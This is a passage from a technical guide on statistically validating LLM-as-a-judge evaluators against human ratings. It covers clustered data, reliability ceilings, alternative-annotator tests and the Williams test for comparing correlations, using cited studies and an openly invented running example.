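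For FED, m is 3. If we assume an ICC of 0.3, which would not be unusual, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so the 372 replies carry about as much information as 232 independent ones. With 372 independent replies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.10 to reach p < 0.05, and the significance marks that Yeh and colleagues give for FED's replies follow this threshold. With 232, it would have to exceed about 0.13. Three of the judges they mark as significant, with Spearman correlations of 0.117, 0.118 and 0.125, would fall below that threshold.

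The formula is exact for an average but only a rough guide for a correlation. A correlation loses precision mainly when both the human scores and the judge's scores cluster by session. If the human scores differ a lot between sessions but the judge's scores vary at random within and between sessions, the loss is small.

Sessions can also be clustered, because those from the same student tend to be similar. In a second experiment, Gou tested each counselling model on 50 simulated students with ten weekly sessions each. At the same ICC of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7, so the 500 sessions would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones. Gou handled this properly by resampling whole students when computing intervals. The comparison with the experts avoided the problem by drawing only one session per student. A smaller check in the same paper, of whether students use more distressed language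 after more stressful events, was less careful because it shuffled stress levels across all 1,248 sessions. Gou acknowledges that this ignores the similarity between sessions from the same student.

Which cluster matters depends on the claim. FED offers 124 observations for testing whether a judge works on new conversations with Meena, Mitsuku and people. A claim that the judge works on new chatbots would rest on only two chatbots and a human comparison, and rating more replies would not change that.

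### Ranking answers to the same question

When several outputs answer the same prompt, researchers can compute the correlation inside each prompt and average. Chen and colleagues did this in AEOLLM-2, the competition between judges of research reports. They chose 40 questions and wrote four versions of the prompt for each. Four research systems answered every version, which made 16 reports per question and 640 in all. For each question q, they computed Spearman's coefficient, ρ_q, over its 16 reports. The final figure is

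ρ = (1/Q) Σ ρ_q

with Q the number of questions. The judge gets no credit for knowing that some topics lead to better reports than others, and no penalty for being strict on one topic and lenient on another.

The best entry, from the team RSLIR, reached 0.707 for overall quality. ISLab followed at 0.702, and the best general-purpose model with a plain prompt, GLM-4.7, reached 0.618. These figures come from the half of the data that the organisers kept hidden, which holds 320 reports. That is 20 questions if the split kept each question's reports together, which is consistent with the published accuracies. A ρ_q from one question's 16 reports has a standard error of about 0.26 when the true value is zero. Averaging over 20 questions reduces this to about 0.06. The difference of 0.005 between the top two is negligible by comparison, even though both judges scored the same reports.

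The judge's task here is probably easier than in everyday use, for two reasons. The organisers wrote the four prompt versions to produce reports of different quality, some detailed and balanced, others thin or slanted. The same four systems also answered every question, so a judge that rates the better system higher gets credit for that on all 20 questions. Calculating the correlation within each question removes differences between questions but not differences between systems. A developer who wants to pick the best of 16 reports from one system would need the correlation within each question and system, which here would mean ranking four reports at a time.

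*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also computes its measures within each query and averages them by default. One of its six datasets has only four literature surveys per topic (164 surveys on 41 topics). Without ties, Spearman's coefficient for four items can take only 11 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so only the average over topics is informative.

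### Ranking whole systems

Averaging each system's scores before correlating them tends to raise the correlation sharply. On DSTC9, Yeh and colleagues found that the judge FlowScore correlated with human ratings at only 0.140 across conversations but at 0.900 across systems. If a judge's score for a conversation is mostly noise with a little signal, averaging over 200 conversations keeps the signal and cuts the noise by a factor of about 14. FlowScore could therefore be useful for ranking systems on a leaderboard even if it can't pick out bad conversations.

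Averaging also keeps a judge's consistent mistakes. For GRADE, which scores whether a reply fits the topic, the correlation with human ratings went from −0.070 across DSTC9 conversations to −0.482 across systems. Which judge is better can also depend on the level. FED's correlation was slightly higher than DynaEval's across conversations (0.120 versus 0.101) but much lower across systems (0.391 versus 0.727).

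A system-level correlation has the drawback of using very few data points. Yeh and colleagues' DSTC9 data seems to cover 11 systems, not the 20 they state. They report a correlation of 0.900 for FlowScore, which is possible with untied ranks of 11 systems but not of 20, where the nearest values are 0.899 and 0.901. The paper's significance marks also fit 11. With 11 systems, a 95% interval around 0.900 runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.98. Two of the other datasets contain only two systems each, so every judge scored either 1 or −1 on them. Yeh and colleagues call these results much less informative.

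Machine translation has a longer history of ranking systems, and its annual WMT competition between metrics has changed its measure several times. From 2021 to 2023 it used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human raters. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, object that this treats every pair as a clear win or loss. If people find two systems practically equal, the human "winner" is nearly random, but a metric still gains or loses a full point depending on whether it picks the same one.

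Their alternative, *Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, asks how sure the humans and the metric each are. For systems i and j, take the human scores of their translations, sentence by sentence. Swap the two systems' scores on a random selection of sentences, recompute the difference between the averages, and repeat this 1,000 times. The share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in favour of i, is a one-sided p-value, pʰ. It is near 0 if i is clearly better, near 1 if j is clearly better and near 0.5 if they are equal. The same procedure on the metric's scores gives pᵐ. Over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of N systems,

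SPA = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

If the human ratings clearly favour i, with pʰ = 0.01, a metric with pᵐ = 0.49 gets full credit under plain pairwise accuracy and one with pᵐ = 0.51 gets none. Soft pairwise accuracy gives them 0.52 and 0.50. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 makes the soft version identical to the plain one.

This smoothness lets the soft version separate more metrics. The English-to-German data from WMT-22 had 14 systems, which make 91 pairs, so plain accuracy could take only 92 values. The 21 metrics all scored between 0.626 and 0.813 and shared just 11 values, with five metrics tied on one of them. The soft version gave 21 different values. It also varied less when Thompson and colleagues dropped some of the systems or sentences, because a pair near the borderline no longer changes the count by a whole point. With the soft version, 163 of the 210 comparisons between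 two metrics were significant, up from 108 with plain accuracy. Across six datasets from 2022 and 2023, the number of significant comparisons rose by 31% on average. WMT adopted the measure for its 2024 competition.

Finding more significant differences between metrics is an advantage only if the measure rewards the right thing, and Thompson and colleagues say that nobody knows the true ranking of metrics. One could object that the human p-value depends on how many ratings the organisers paid for. A very consistent metric might detect a real but small difference that there were too few raters to confirm, and it would be marked down for its statistical confidence.

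The counselling data give an example with a language-model judge. On the basic qualities, the gap between the two corpora has a one-sided p-value of about 0.13 for the experts and 0.001 for GPT-4o, using a normal approximation and assuming the same spread in both corpora. Plain accuracy would give GPT-4o full credit for ordering the corpora correctly, while the soft version would give it 0.87. Whether that 0.13 deduction is fair depends on why GPT-4o's p-value is so low. Its standard error is small because it gives nearly every session the same high score, and such consistency doesn't mean the scores are accurate.

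## How the human ratings limit and shift the result

The human reference ratings contain errors, and the correlations so far are not corrected for them. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between sessions rather than from these errors. If two raters are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability of either rater's ratings.

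Errors on either side weaken a correlation. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and the result is known as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human reference × reliability of the judge)

The true correlation is the one that error-free ratings and scores would give. The judge's reliability is the correlation between its scores in two runs. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and a reasonable approximation for Spearman's.

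Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors. If one rater has reliability R₁, the average of k raters has

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With R₁ = 0.5, three raters give 1.5/2 = 0.75. Suppose the invented team had used one such rater per session. More raters would have raised both judges' correlations without any change to the judges:

| Human reference | Reliability | Baseline judge | New judge | Gain |
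|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Average of three | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The baseline would score 0.55 against three raters, higher than the new judge's 0.52 against one. A difference between 0.52 in one paper and 0.55 in another may therefore come entirely from the number of raters. Gains over a baseline also grow with the reliability of the ratings, so they aren't comparable across papers with different panels of raters.

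Averaging a judge's own scores has the same effect. If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.8, the average of three runs has a reliability of 0.92, and a correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings rises to 0.48. Averaging three runs of a new judge but running the baseline only once therefore biases the comparison in the new judge's favor.

### The highest correlation a judge can reach

Even a perfect judge can't predict raters' errors, which limits its correlation with their ratings. If the true correlation and the judge's reliability are both 1, the observed correlation is √(reliability of the human reference), which is 0.71 for the single rater above and 0.87 for the average of three.

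Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates this ceiling from the individual ratings. The perfect judge is defined as one that gives each item the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Its correlation with the actual averages is

ceiling = √((V − E) / V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. E is the part of V that comes from rater error. It equals the variance of each item's ratings divided by that item's number of raters, averaged over items. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent formula.

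If the estimated ceiling is right, two similar panels' ratings of the same items should correlate at the square of the ceiling. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, so he split the ratings in each of four datasets in half. The halves correlated at 0.80, 0.70, 0.28 and 0.50, close to the squared ceilings of 0.80, 0.71, 0.28 and 0.48. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a standard reliability measure, was less accurate on film ratings. It gave 0.90 when the halves correlated at 0.73, probably because some films had a handful of ratings and others had hundreds.

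The ceiling helps explain why a judge does badly on some items. A program that predicts the sound quality of speech correlated at 0.87 with human ratings overall but at 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceilings were 0.95 overall and 0.70 on the distorted clips. Noisy ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the program also did worse relative to the ceiling, reaching 92% of it overall and only 56% on the distorted clips.

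The agreement between two raters is sometimes mistaken for the ceiling. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, had three crowdworkers rate each chatbot reply. The median Spearman correlation between two workers was 0.403, but the judge reached 0.577 against a label that combined all three. It would be wrong to call this superhuman. If 0.403 is the reliability of one worker, the average of three has a reliability of 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82. A fairer human comparison is one worker against the average of three others, which the attenuation formula puts at about 0.52. (These figures are rough, because Deriu and Cieliebak weighted the workers by estimated trustworthiness instead of averaging them equally.)

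### Counselling sessions with one rating each

Hallmen and André (2026) use the word "ceiling" carefully in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. They used 195 simulated sessions from one university. Medical students discussed a tick bite in 57 of them and a child's vaccination in 53, and trainee teachers talked to parents in the other 85. Three small language models scored the transcripts for qualities such as empathy and active listening. One model was used with two different sets of questions, so there were four judges. A regression then combined their scores with some nonverbal features to predict an expert's overall rating.

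When Hallmen and André trained the regression on two of the three collections and tested it on the third, the Spearman correlations were 0.49, 0.52 and 0.60, averaging 0.53. Training and testing within the same collection gave only 0.42. Averaging the three correlations avoids the distortion that pooling the sessions could cause.

Each session's target was a single expert's rating. The square root of the ICC, √ICC, was 0.73 for the teachers and 0.88 to 0.92 for the medical students. Hallmen and André call this "a rough reliability reference rather than a strict ceiling", for which there are several good reasons:

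- The formula was made for Pearson's correlation, and ties affect Spearman's differently.
- The reliabilities come from small subsets. The teachers' figure rests on 24 sessions and a slightly different question from the one the judge had to predict.
- The formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the rater's. One expert rated all the tick-bite sessions, so a model trained on those ratings could learn that expert's habits and exceed √ICC. Training on the other collections makes this less likely.

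On the 24 sessions in the study, the average of four experts' ratings correlated at 0.57 with the target ratings. Correcting for the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, 0.82 and 0.53, gives 0.57/√(0.82 × 0.53), or about 0.86. Hallmen and André take this as evidence that both sets measure the same thing. But with 24 sessions, a 95% interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.22 to 0.79. Dividing both ends by the same factor gives 0.33 to 1.20, so the correction makes the estimate larger but not more precise.

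A simpler comparison is how well other people's ratings correlate with the expert's. The actors who played the patients or parents in the medical sessions also rated the sessions, and their ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.33 for tick bites and 0.47 for vaccination. The model's ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.49 and 0.52.

### One judge and two panels

Human ratings can be highly reliable and still be useless for a given comparison of AI judges. Narayanan found this in SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes score the same summaries. The largest model's scores, from 32 billion parameters, had the Pearson correlations given earlier, 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07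 with the crowdworkers.

The choice of panel can also reverse a gain. The correlations below are averages over the four qualities:

| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| Gain | +0.066 | −0.014 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |

With the experts, the larger model's gain is about the same as the invented team's 0.07. With the crowdworkers, it is a small loss.

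Correcting for noise in the human ratings wouldn't reveal mistakes that the raters share. The 32-billion-parameter judge's correlations for coherence are 0.568 with the experts and 0.030 with the crowdworkers. Dividing by the panels' ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91 gives 0.64 and 0.033. Both panels look sound because reliability only measures whether raters agree with each other, so the formula counts any shared mistakes as true quality.

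The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as badly as the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07, so the judge is not the cause of the mismatch. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the news article than on the system, but the two together explain at most a sixth of the variation, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on is unexplained.

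The experts' reliability is probably overstated. In the second round of rating, they could see each other's first scores, so their errors were not independent. Narayanan concludes only that the panels aren't interchangeable, not that the experts were right. The result comes from one dataset, and of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had what was needed to repeat this analysis on single items.

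*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to correct a judge's systematic differences from people, but the correction would still depend on which people supplied the labels.

### Can the judge replace one of the raters?

A correlation with the average rating doesn't show whether a judge is as good as a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test this directly. The alt-test, as they call it, needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

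1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how closely that person's rating matches the others' ratings, and how closely the judge's does.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly above the person's share minus a margin, which is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The margin is there because the judge is cheaper.
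4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed the threshold on every dataset except SummEval and MT-Bench. When four rated examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval.

The criterion for "winning" is generous, because the judge can win even when the expert is better twice as often. Suppose that the judge matches the other raters better on 15% of items, the expert does on 30%, and they tie on the remaining 55%. Ties count for both, so the shares are 70% and 85%. With enough items, the judge wins despite this difference of 0.15.

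The alt-test also judges numerical ratings by their distance from human ratings rather than by correlation, so a judge can do well by staying near the most common score. On SummEval, Mistral-v3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, but 62% of the time it matched the other experts at least as well as a randomly chosen expert did. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but managed this only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to imbalanced ratings. A new judge could therefore beat the baseline on one measure and lose on the other, so the alt-test can't replace a test for a gain in correlation.

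Trying many judges makes it easier to find one that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to grading student answers. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed, and that figure is a better guide for someone who has to choose a combination in advance.

The number of items each person rates also limits which tests are possible. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on structuring a language model's reasoning, 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts. That was too few to test the judge against each person separately, so the paper reported only how often the judge did at least as well as the person left out.

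### A version for changing panels

All three of the alt-test's inventors helped to write a successor that doesn't need to know who gave which rating. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each. They then replace one of the three with the judge's and compare the agreement within the two panels. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They repeat this 300 times, and the judge passes if

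alpha with the judge − alpha without + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without) > 0

in about 95% of the repetitions. In simulations, where the correct labels were known, this test accepted more of the judges that really were better than the people than the alt-test did, at the same rate of wrong acceptances. On real data, 18 models produced 201 pairs of judge and dataset, and 71 of them passed with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. One image dataset had independent correct labels. There, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

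The test allows a larger drop in alpha when human agreement is lower, so a judge that answers at random can pass if agreement is low enough. Such a judge makes agreement random in two of the three pairs of ratings on each item, which cuts alpha to about a third. If the human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, and the judge fails because the test allows a drop of only 0.04. But if the human alpha is 0.05, it falls by only about 0.03, and the judge can pass because the allowed drop is 0.095. Omar and colleagues saw random judges start to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only for an alpha of at least 0.2.

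A pass is also weak evidence that the judge agrees with raters who hold a minority view. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest testing each group separately if both views matter. No test of this kind can detect a bias that the judge shares with all the raters.

### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* compares 54 judges with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. A judge first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, which 36 judges reached. The second step computes Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator, averages the three values, and compares the result with the kappas between the annotators:

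z = (judge's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

The paper calls the 23 judges with z between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with z above 1 "super-consistent". The other nine fell below −1.

A fixed threshold of 0.80 is hard to carry over to other data. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, a judge's correlation with the average of three such raters can reach at most 0.75, so even a perfect judge would fail. The second step has a more serious weakness: its standard deviation is very imprecise because three annotators form only three pairs. The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.728 and a z of −1.55, while Llama-3.1-8B has a slightly higher kappa, 0.730, and a much lower z, −2.73. According to the paper, the human average varies with the judge in the group, but the formula uses only the human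 pairs, which should be the same for every judge.

*Judge's Verdict* leaves open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss nuances. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the attenuation formula partly explains these judges' high agreement with people. Two people with reliability 0.80 correlate at 0.80. A judge with reliability 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.95 with them would correlate with each at 0.83. The judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, even though it measures something slightly different. *Judge's Verdict* also averages each judge's scores from two prompts, which would make the judges more consistent.

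### When the reference is another model

Some studies replace human ratings with scores from a larger model. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small judges with human ratings on SummEval, but with the scores of two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, on MT-Bench. The best Spearman correlation on MT-Bench was 0.57. The paper labels the two kinds of result separately, which is good practice because they would look the same in a table.

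The 0.57 measures how well a small model can stand in for a large one, which is useful to someone who already trusts the large model and wants to save money. But the figure also rises when a small judge repeats the large model's mistakes, and a judge from the same family may share more of them.

The small judge's agreement of 0.57 with the large model is very little evidence of how well it agrees with people. If 0.57 were a Pearson correlation and the large model correlated with human ratings at 0.70, the small judge's correlation with those ratings could be anything from −0.19 to 0.99.

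## Testing the difference between two correlations

The invented team claims that its judge's correlation with the human ratings, 0.52, is really higher than the baseline's 0.45. To support this claim, the team has to test the gain of 0.07 itself. Authors often report other statistics next to their correlations that are easy to mistake for such a test.

### Statistics that do not test the gain

Papers most often report a separate p-value for each correlation. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score conversations between simulated customers and AI agents that handle bookings. Six people rated 60 of these conversations. The judge's Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.457 for coherence (p = 0.0002) and 0.525 for helpfulness (p = 0.00002).

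The null hypothesis behind both p-values is a correlation of zero, so they show that the judge does better than a random ordering. That is a low bar, because with 60 conversations any correlation above about 0.25 would be statistically significant. The approximate 95% intervals, 0.22 to 0.64 for coherence and 0.30 to 0.70 for helpfulness, are more informative. Winata and colleagues tested no baseline judge and claim no gain, but a paper that does claim a gain can't support it with p-values like these. In the running example, both judges' correlations have p-values below 0.00001, which could easily happen if the judges were equally good.

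It is also a mistake to conclude that two correlations differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, points out that with 120 items a correlation of 0.180 is significantly different from zero and one of 0.179 is not. He also reanalyzed a published study of 73 programming students. Their grades correlated significantly with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (−0.22) but not on the left (−0.13). A direct test found no significant difference between the two correlations (p = 0.46).

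Comparing two intervals by eye is better, but while intervals that don't overlap indicate a difference, overlapping intervals don't rule one out. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 answers that a GPT-2 model wrote to 100 questions. Nine people rated every answer from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
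| Pearson correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average error in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| 95% interval | 25.7 to 29.9 | 17.0 to 20.5 |

The intervals for the average error don't overlap, which is strong evidence that Qwen's scores are closer to people's. The margin of error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate margins, so intervals that don't overlap always mean a significant difference. The intervals for the correlations do overlap, so they don't show whether that difference is significant. Tiwari's conclusion that Qwen agrees more strongly with people is true of these 300 answers, but the Williams test, explained below, gives p = 0.22 for the gain of 0.065, so there is little evidence that the gain would hold for new answers.

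The difference between two correlations can also be significant when their intervals overlap. If the invented team had rated 400 sessions and found the same correlations, the intervals would run from 0.44 to 0.59 for the new judge and from 0.37 to 0.52 for the baseline. They would overlap by about half their length, but the gain would still be significant (p = 0.01).

Finally, some authors use a test for independent samples. The standard one converts each correlation with Fisher's transformation:

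z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The converted value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. The team's correlations convert to 0.576 and 0.485. Their difference is 0.092, with a standard error of √(1/97 + 1/97) = 0.144, so it is 0.64 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.52. This calculation would be correct if each judge had scored a different 100 sessions.

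### The Williams test

Pairing roughly halves the standard error of the gain here. Across samples of 100 sessions, the new judge's correlation would have a standard error of about 0.073 and the baseline's about 0.080. If the two correlations varied independently, the gain would have a standard error of 0.108. But because both judges score the same sessions, the two correlations would themselves correlate at about 0.75 across samples, which reduces the standard error of the gain to 0.055.

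The Williams test, published in 1959, makes this adjustment using only four numbers:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³ ) )

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

- r₁ is the new judge's correlation with the human reference.
- r₂ is the baseline judge's correlation with the human reference.
- r₁₂ is the correlation between the two judges' scores.
- n is the number of sessions.
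- r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂.

K is 1 when all three correlations are zero. It falls to 0 when a linear formula can predict one set of scores perfectly from the other two. A small K means there is little unexplained variation that could produce a gain by chance.

In the running example,

K = 1 − 0.2704 − 0.2025 − 0.64 + 2 × 0.52 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.2615

The numerator is 99 × 1.80 = 178.2. The denominator is 2 × 0.2615 × 99/97 + 0.485² × 0.20³ = 0.534 + 0.002 = 0.536. So t = 0.07 × √(178.2/0.536) = 1.28. If the true gain is zero, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 = 97 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.20.

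The same gain of 0.07 can give very different results:

| Sessions | Correlation between the judges | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 2.58 | 0.01 |

A given gain therefore takes far fewer sessions to establish when the new judge closely resembles the baseline. This is common, for example when a team changes only the prompt. The table also shows why authors should report the correlation between the judges, which readers need to run the test. García‐Pérez says authors rarely report it.

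When a paper doesn't report the correlation between the two judges' scores, trying a range of plausible values is sometimes enough. The paper on MTDEval, the small judge trained on the verdicts of larger models, doesn't report it. On the team's own benchmark of 600 conversations, MTDEval scored 0.523 against 0.402 for Qwen3-8B. Even if the two judges' scores were unrelated, t would be 2.55 and p about 0.01. So if the conversations are independent, chance in drawing them is an unlikely explanation for the gain. MTDEval's loss on MT-Bench, 0.554 against 0.630 on 320 responses, is less clear, because the p-value is 0.07 if the judges' scores correlate at 0.5 and 0.006 if they correlate at 0.8.

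However, the test doesn't show which correlation coefficient to use. With Pearson's correlation, MTDEval's gain on its own benchmark was only 0.008, and the p-value is above 0.4 if the correlation between the judges is 0.95 or lower.

### How many sessions a gain needs

The t-value grows roughly with the square root of the number of sessions. If the true gain is 0.07, t will vary from sample to sample around its expected value, with a standard deviation of about 1. To exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, in 80% of samples, its expected value must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The team's 100 sessions give 1.28, so it needs about

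100 × (2.80 / 1.28)² ≈ 480 sessions.

If the judges correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same calculation would give about 1,150 sessions. The size of the gain matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of sessions required. If the correlations on the team's other two benchmarks were similar, detecting the gain of 0.12 would take about 160 sessions, and detecting the gain of 0.02 would take nearly 6,000.

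These numbers are useful before the ratings are collected. Putting the observed gain into the formula afterwards gives no information beyond the p-value, and the observed gain may be far from the true one. It is better to use the smallest gain that would persuade someone to switch judges.

Small samples also exaggerate the gains that reach significance. With 100 sessions and a standard error of 0.055, an observed gain must be about 0.11 or more to be significant. If the true gain is 0.07, any significant gain will therefore overestimate it by at least half. When researchers publish mainly significant gains, published gains will tend to be too large.

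### Graham and Baldwin's results

Graham and Baldwin introduced the Williams test to machine translation because researchers proposing new metrics rarely tested whether their gains were statistically significant. They applied it to the metrics in the WMT-12 competition for seven language pairs, using the correlation between each metric's scores for whole translation systems and the human scores.

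For a given language pair, only 34% of the metrics were significantly better than BLEU, the old word-overlap metric, and no metric was significantly better on all seven language pairs. Between 3% (Czech to English) and 82% (English to French) of the differences between metrics were significant. For Spanish to English, TerrorCat had the highest correlation with human scores but was not significantly better than the next four metrics.

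Graham and Baldwin used a one-sided test, which checks only whether one named metric is better than the other. This halves the p-value when the difference is in the predicted direction, so the invented team's 0.20 would become 0.10. A one-sided test is reasonable if the team chose the direction before seeing the data and would treat a loss the same as a tie.

Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking metrics by how many rivals they significantly beat, and the table of t-values above shows why. Suppose two metrics have the same correlation with human ratings and each leads its rivals by 0.07, but one correlates with its rivals at 0.95 and the other at 0.50. Only the first metric's leads would be significant, so the ranking would put a metric that does something new at a disadvantage.

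WMT later used a rule with a related problem. Under this rule, described in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019), a metric counted as a winner if no other metric was significantly better. In 2017 this produced nine joint winners for Chinese to English. The rule avoids naming a single winner on weak evidence, but a metric may win only because the test had too little power to show that another was better, so an unusual metric can now have the advantage.

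### When the assumptions fail

The Williams test assumes that the human ratings and both judges' scores follow a joint normal distribution, that the correlations are Pearson's, and that the items are independent. Judge data often violate all three assumptions.

García‐Pérez compared ten tests for this problem in simulations, with up to 500,000 samples for each combination of correlations and sample size. With normal data, five of the ten were reliable. He recommends the Williams test, whose false positive rate stayed closest to the intended 5%. He also looked at 27 psychology papers from 2023 that had used *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), a software package that runs all ten tests. Ten of the papers didn't name their test, and seven had used one of the unreliable ones.

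With non-normal data, the error rate changed only modestly when all the variables had flat or mildly skewed distributions. It was far from 5% when the distributions produced occasional extreme values, and larger samples made this worse. This is a concern for chatbot sessions, where a few disastrous conversations may score far below the rest. Checking for normality first is of limited help, because small samples from non-normal distributions often pass the check.

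Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, which have no extreme values, so researchers can put it into the Williams formula. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, did this and added a bootstrap interval for each difference. The formula is still only an approximation. Untied ranks have a flat distribution, and García‐Pérez found that with flat distributions the test gives somewhat too many false positives as the correlations move away from zero. Ranks with many ties have other distributions.

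We can roughly estimate the size of the error from the formula for the confidence interval around a single Spearman correlation. On the Fisher scale, the standard error of a Spearman correlation is √(1 + r²/2) times that of a Pearson correlation, or about 1.06 times in the running example. If the standard error of the gain grew by the same factor, t would fall from 1.28 to 1.21 and p would rise from 0.20 to 0.23. This wouldn't change any conclusion here, but it could when the p-value is near 0.05.

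Kendall's tau fits the formula less well, because it is based on pairs of items and has a different sampling error. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) still applied the formula to tau to compare judges on 1,056 stories. The best language-model judge, Beluga-13B, had an average correlation of 0.25 with human ratings across all stories, against at most 0.18 for older metrics. Many of these differences were significant at p < 0.01. When Chhun and colleagues first averaged the scores for each story-writing system, Beluga-13B reached 0.70 and the best older metrics 0.57. This larger gain was not significant, as every p-value was above 0.11.

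Chhun and colleagues argue that Beluga-13B is probably still the better judge of systems, because each system's average draws on many stories. The averages are precise, so new stories from the same systems might well produce the same ranking. But there were only about ten systems, and rating more stories from each would not show how the judges compare on other systems.

They also corrected for running many tests, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The need for a correction depends on the claim. A team that says its judge beats all 15 baselines must reach p < 0.05 in all 15 tests, but doesn't have to correct for their number. If it instead picks out the baselines it happened to beat, it needs a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 15 tests each p-value would have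 to be below 0.0033.

Dependence between items is harder to correct for within the formula, which treats all n items as independent. Tiwari's 300 answers include three to each question, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the p-value of 0.22 implies. Resampling methods can account for this dependence.

### The paired bootstrap and the permutation test

The bootstrap imitates the act of drawing new sessions by drawing repeatedly from the ones at hand. For the invented team, it works like this:

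1. Draw 100 sessions at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each session's human rating and both judges' scores together.
2. Compute both judges' correlations with the human ratings on this new sample, and subtract to get the gain.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 gains and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval for the gain.

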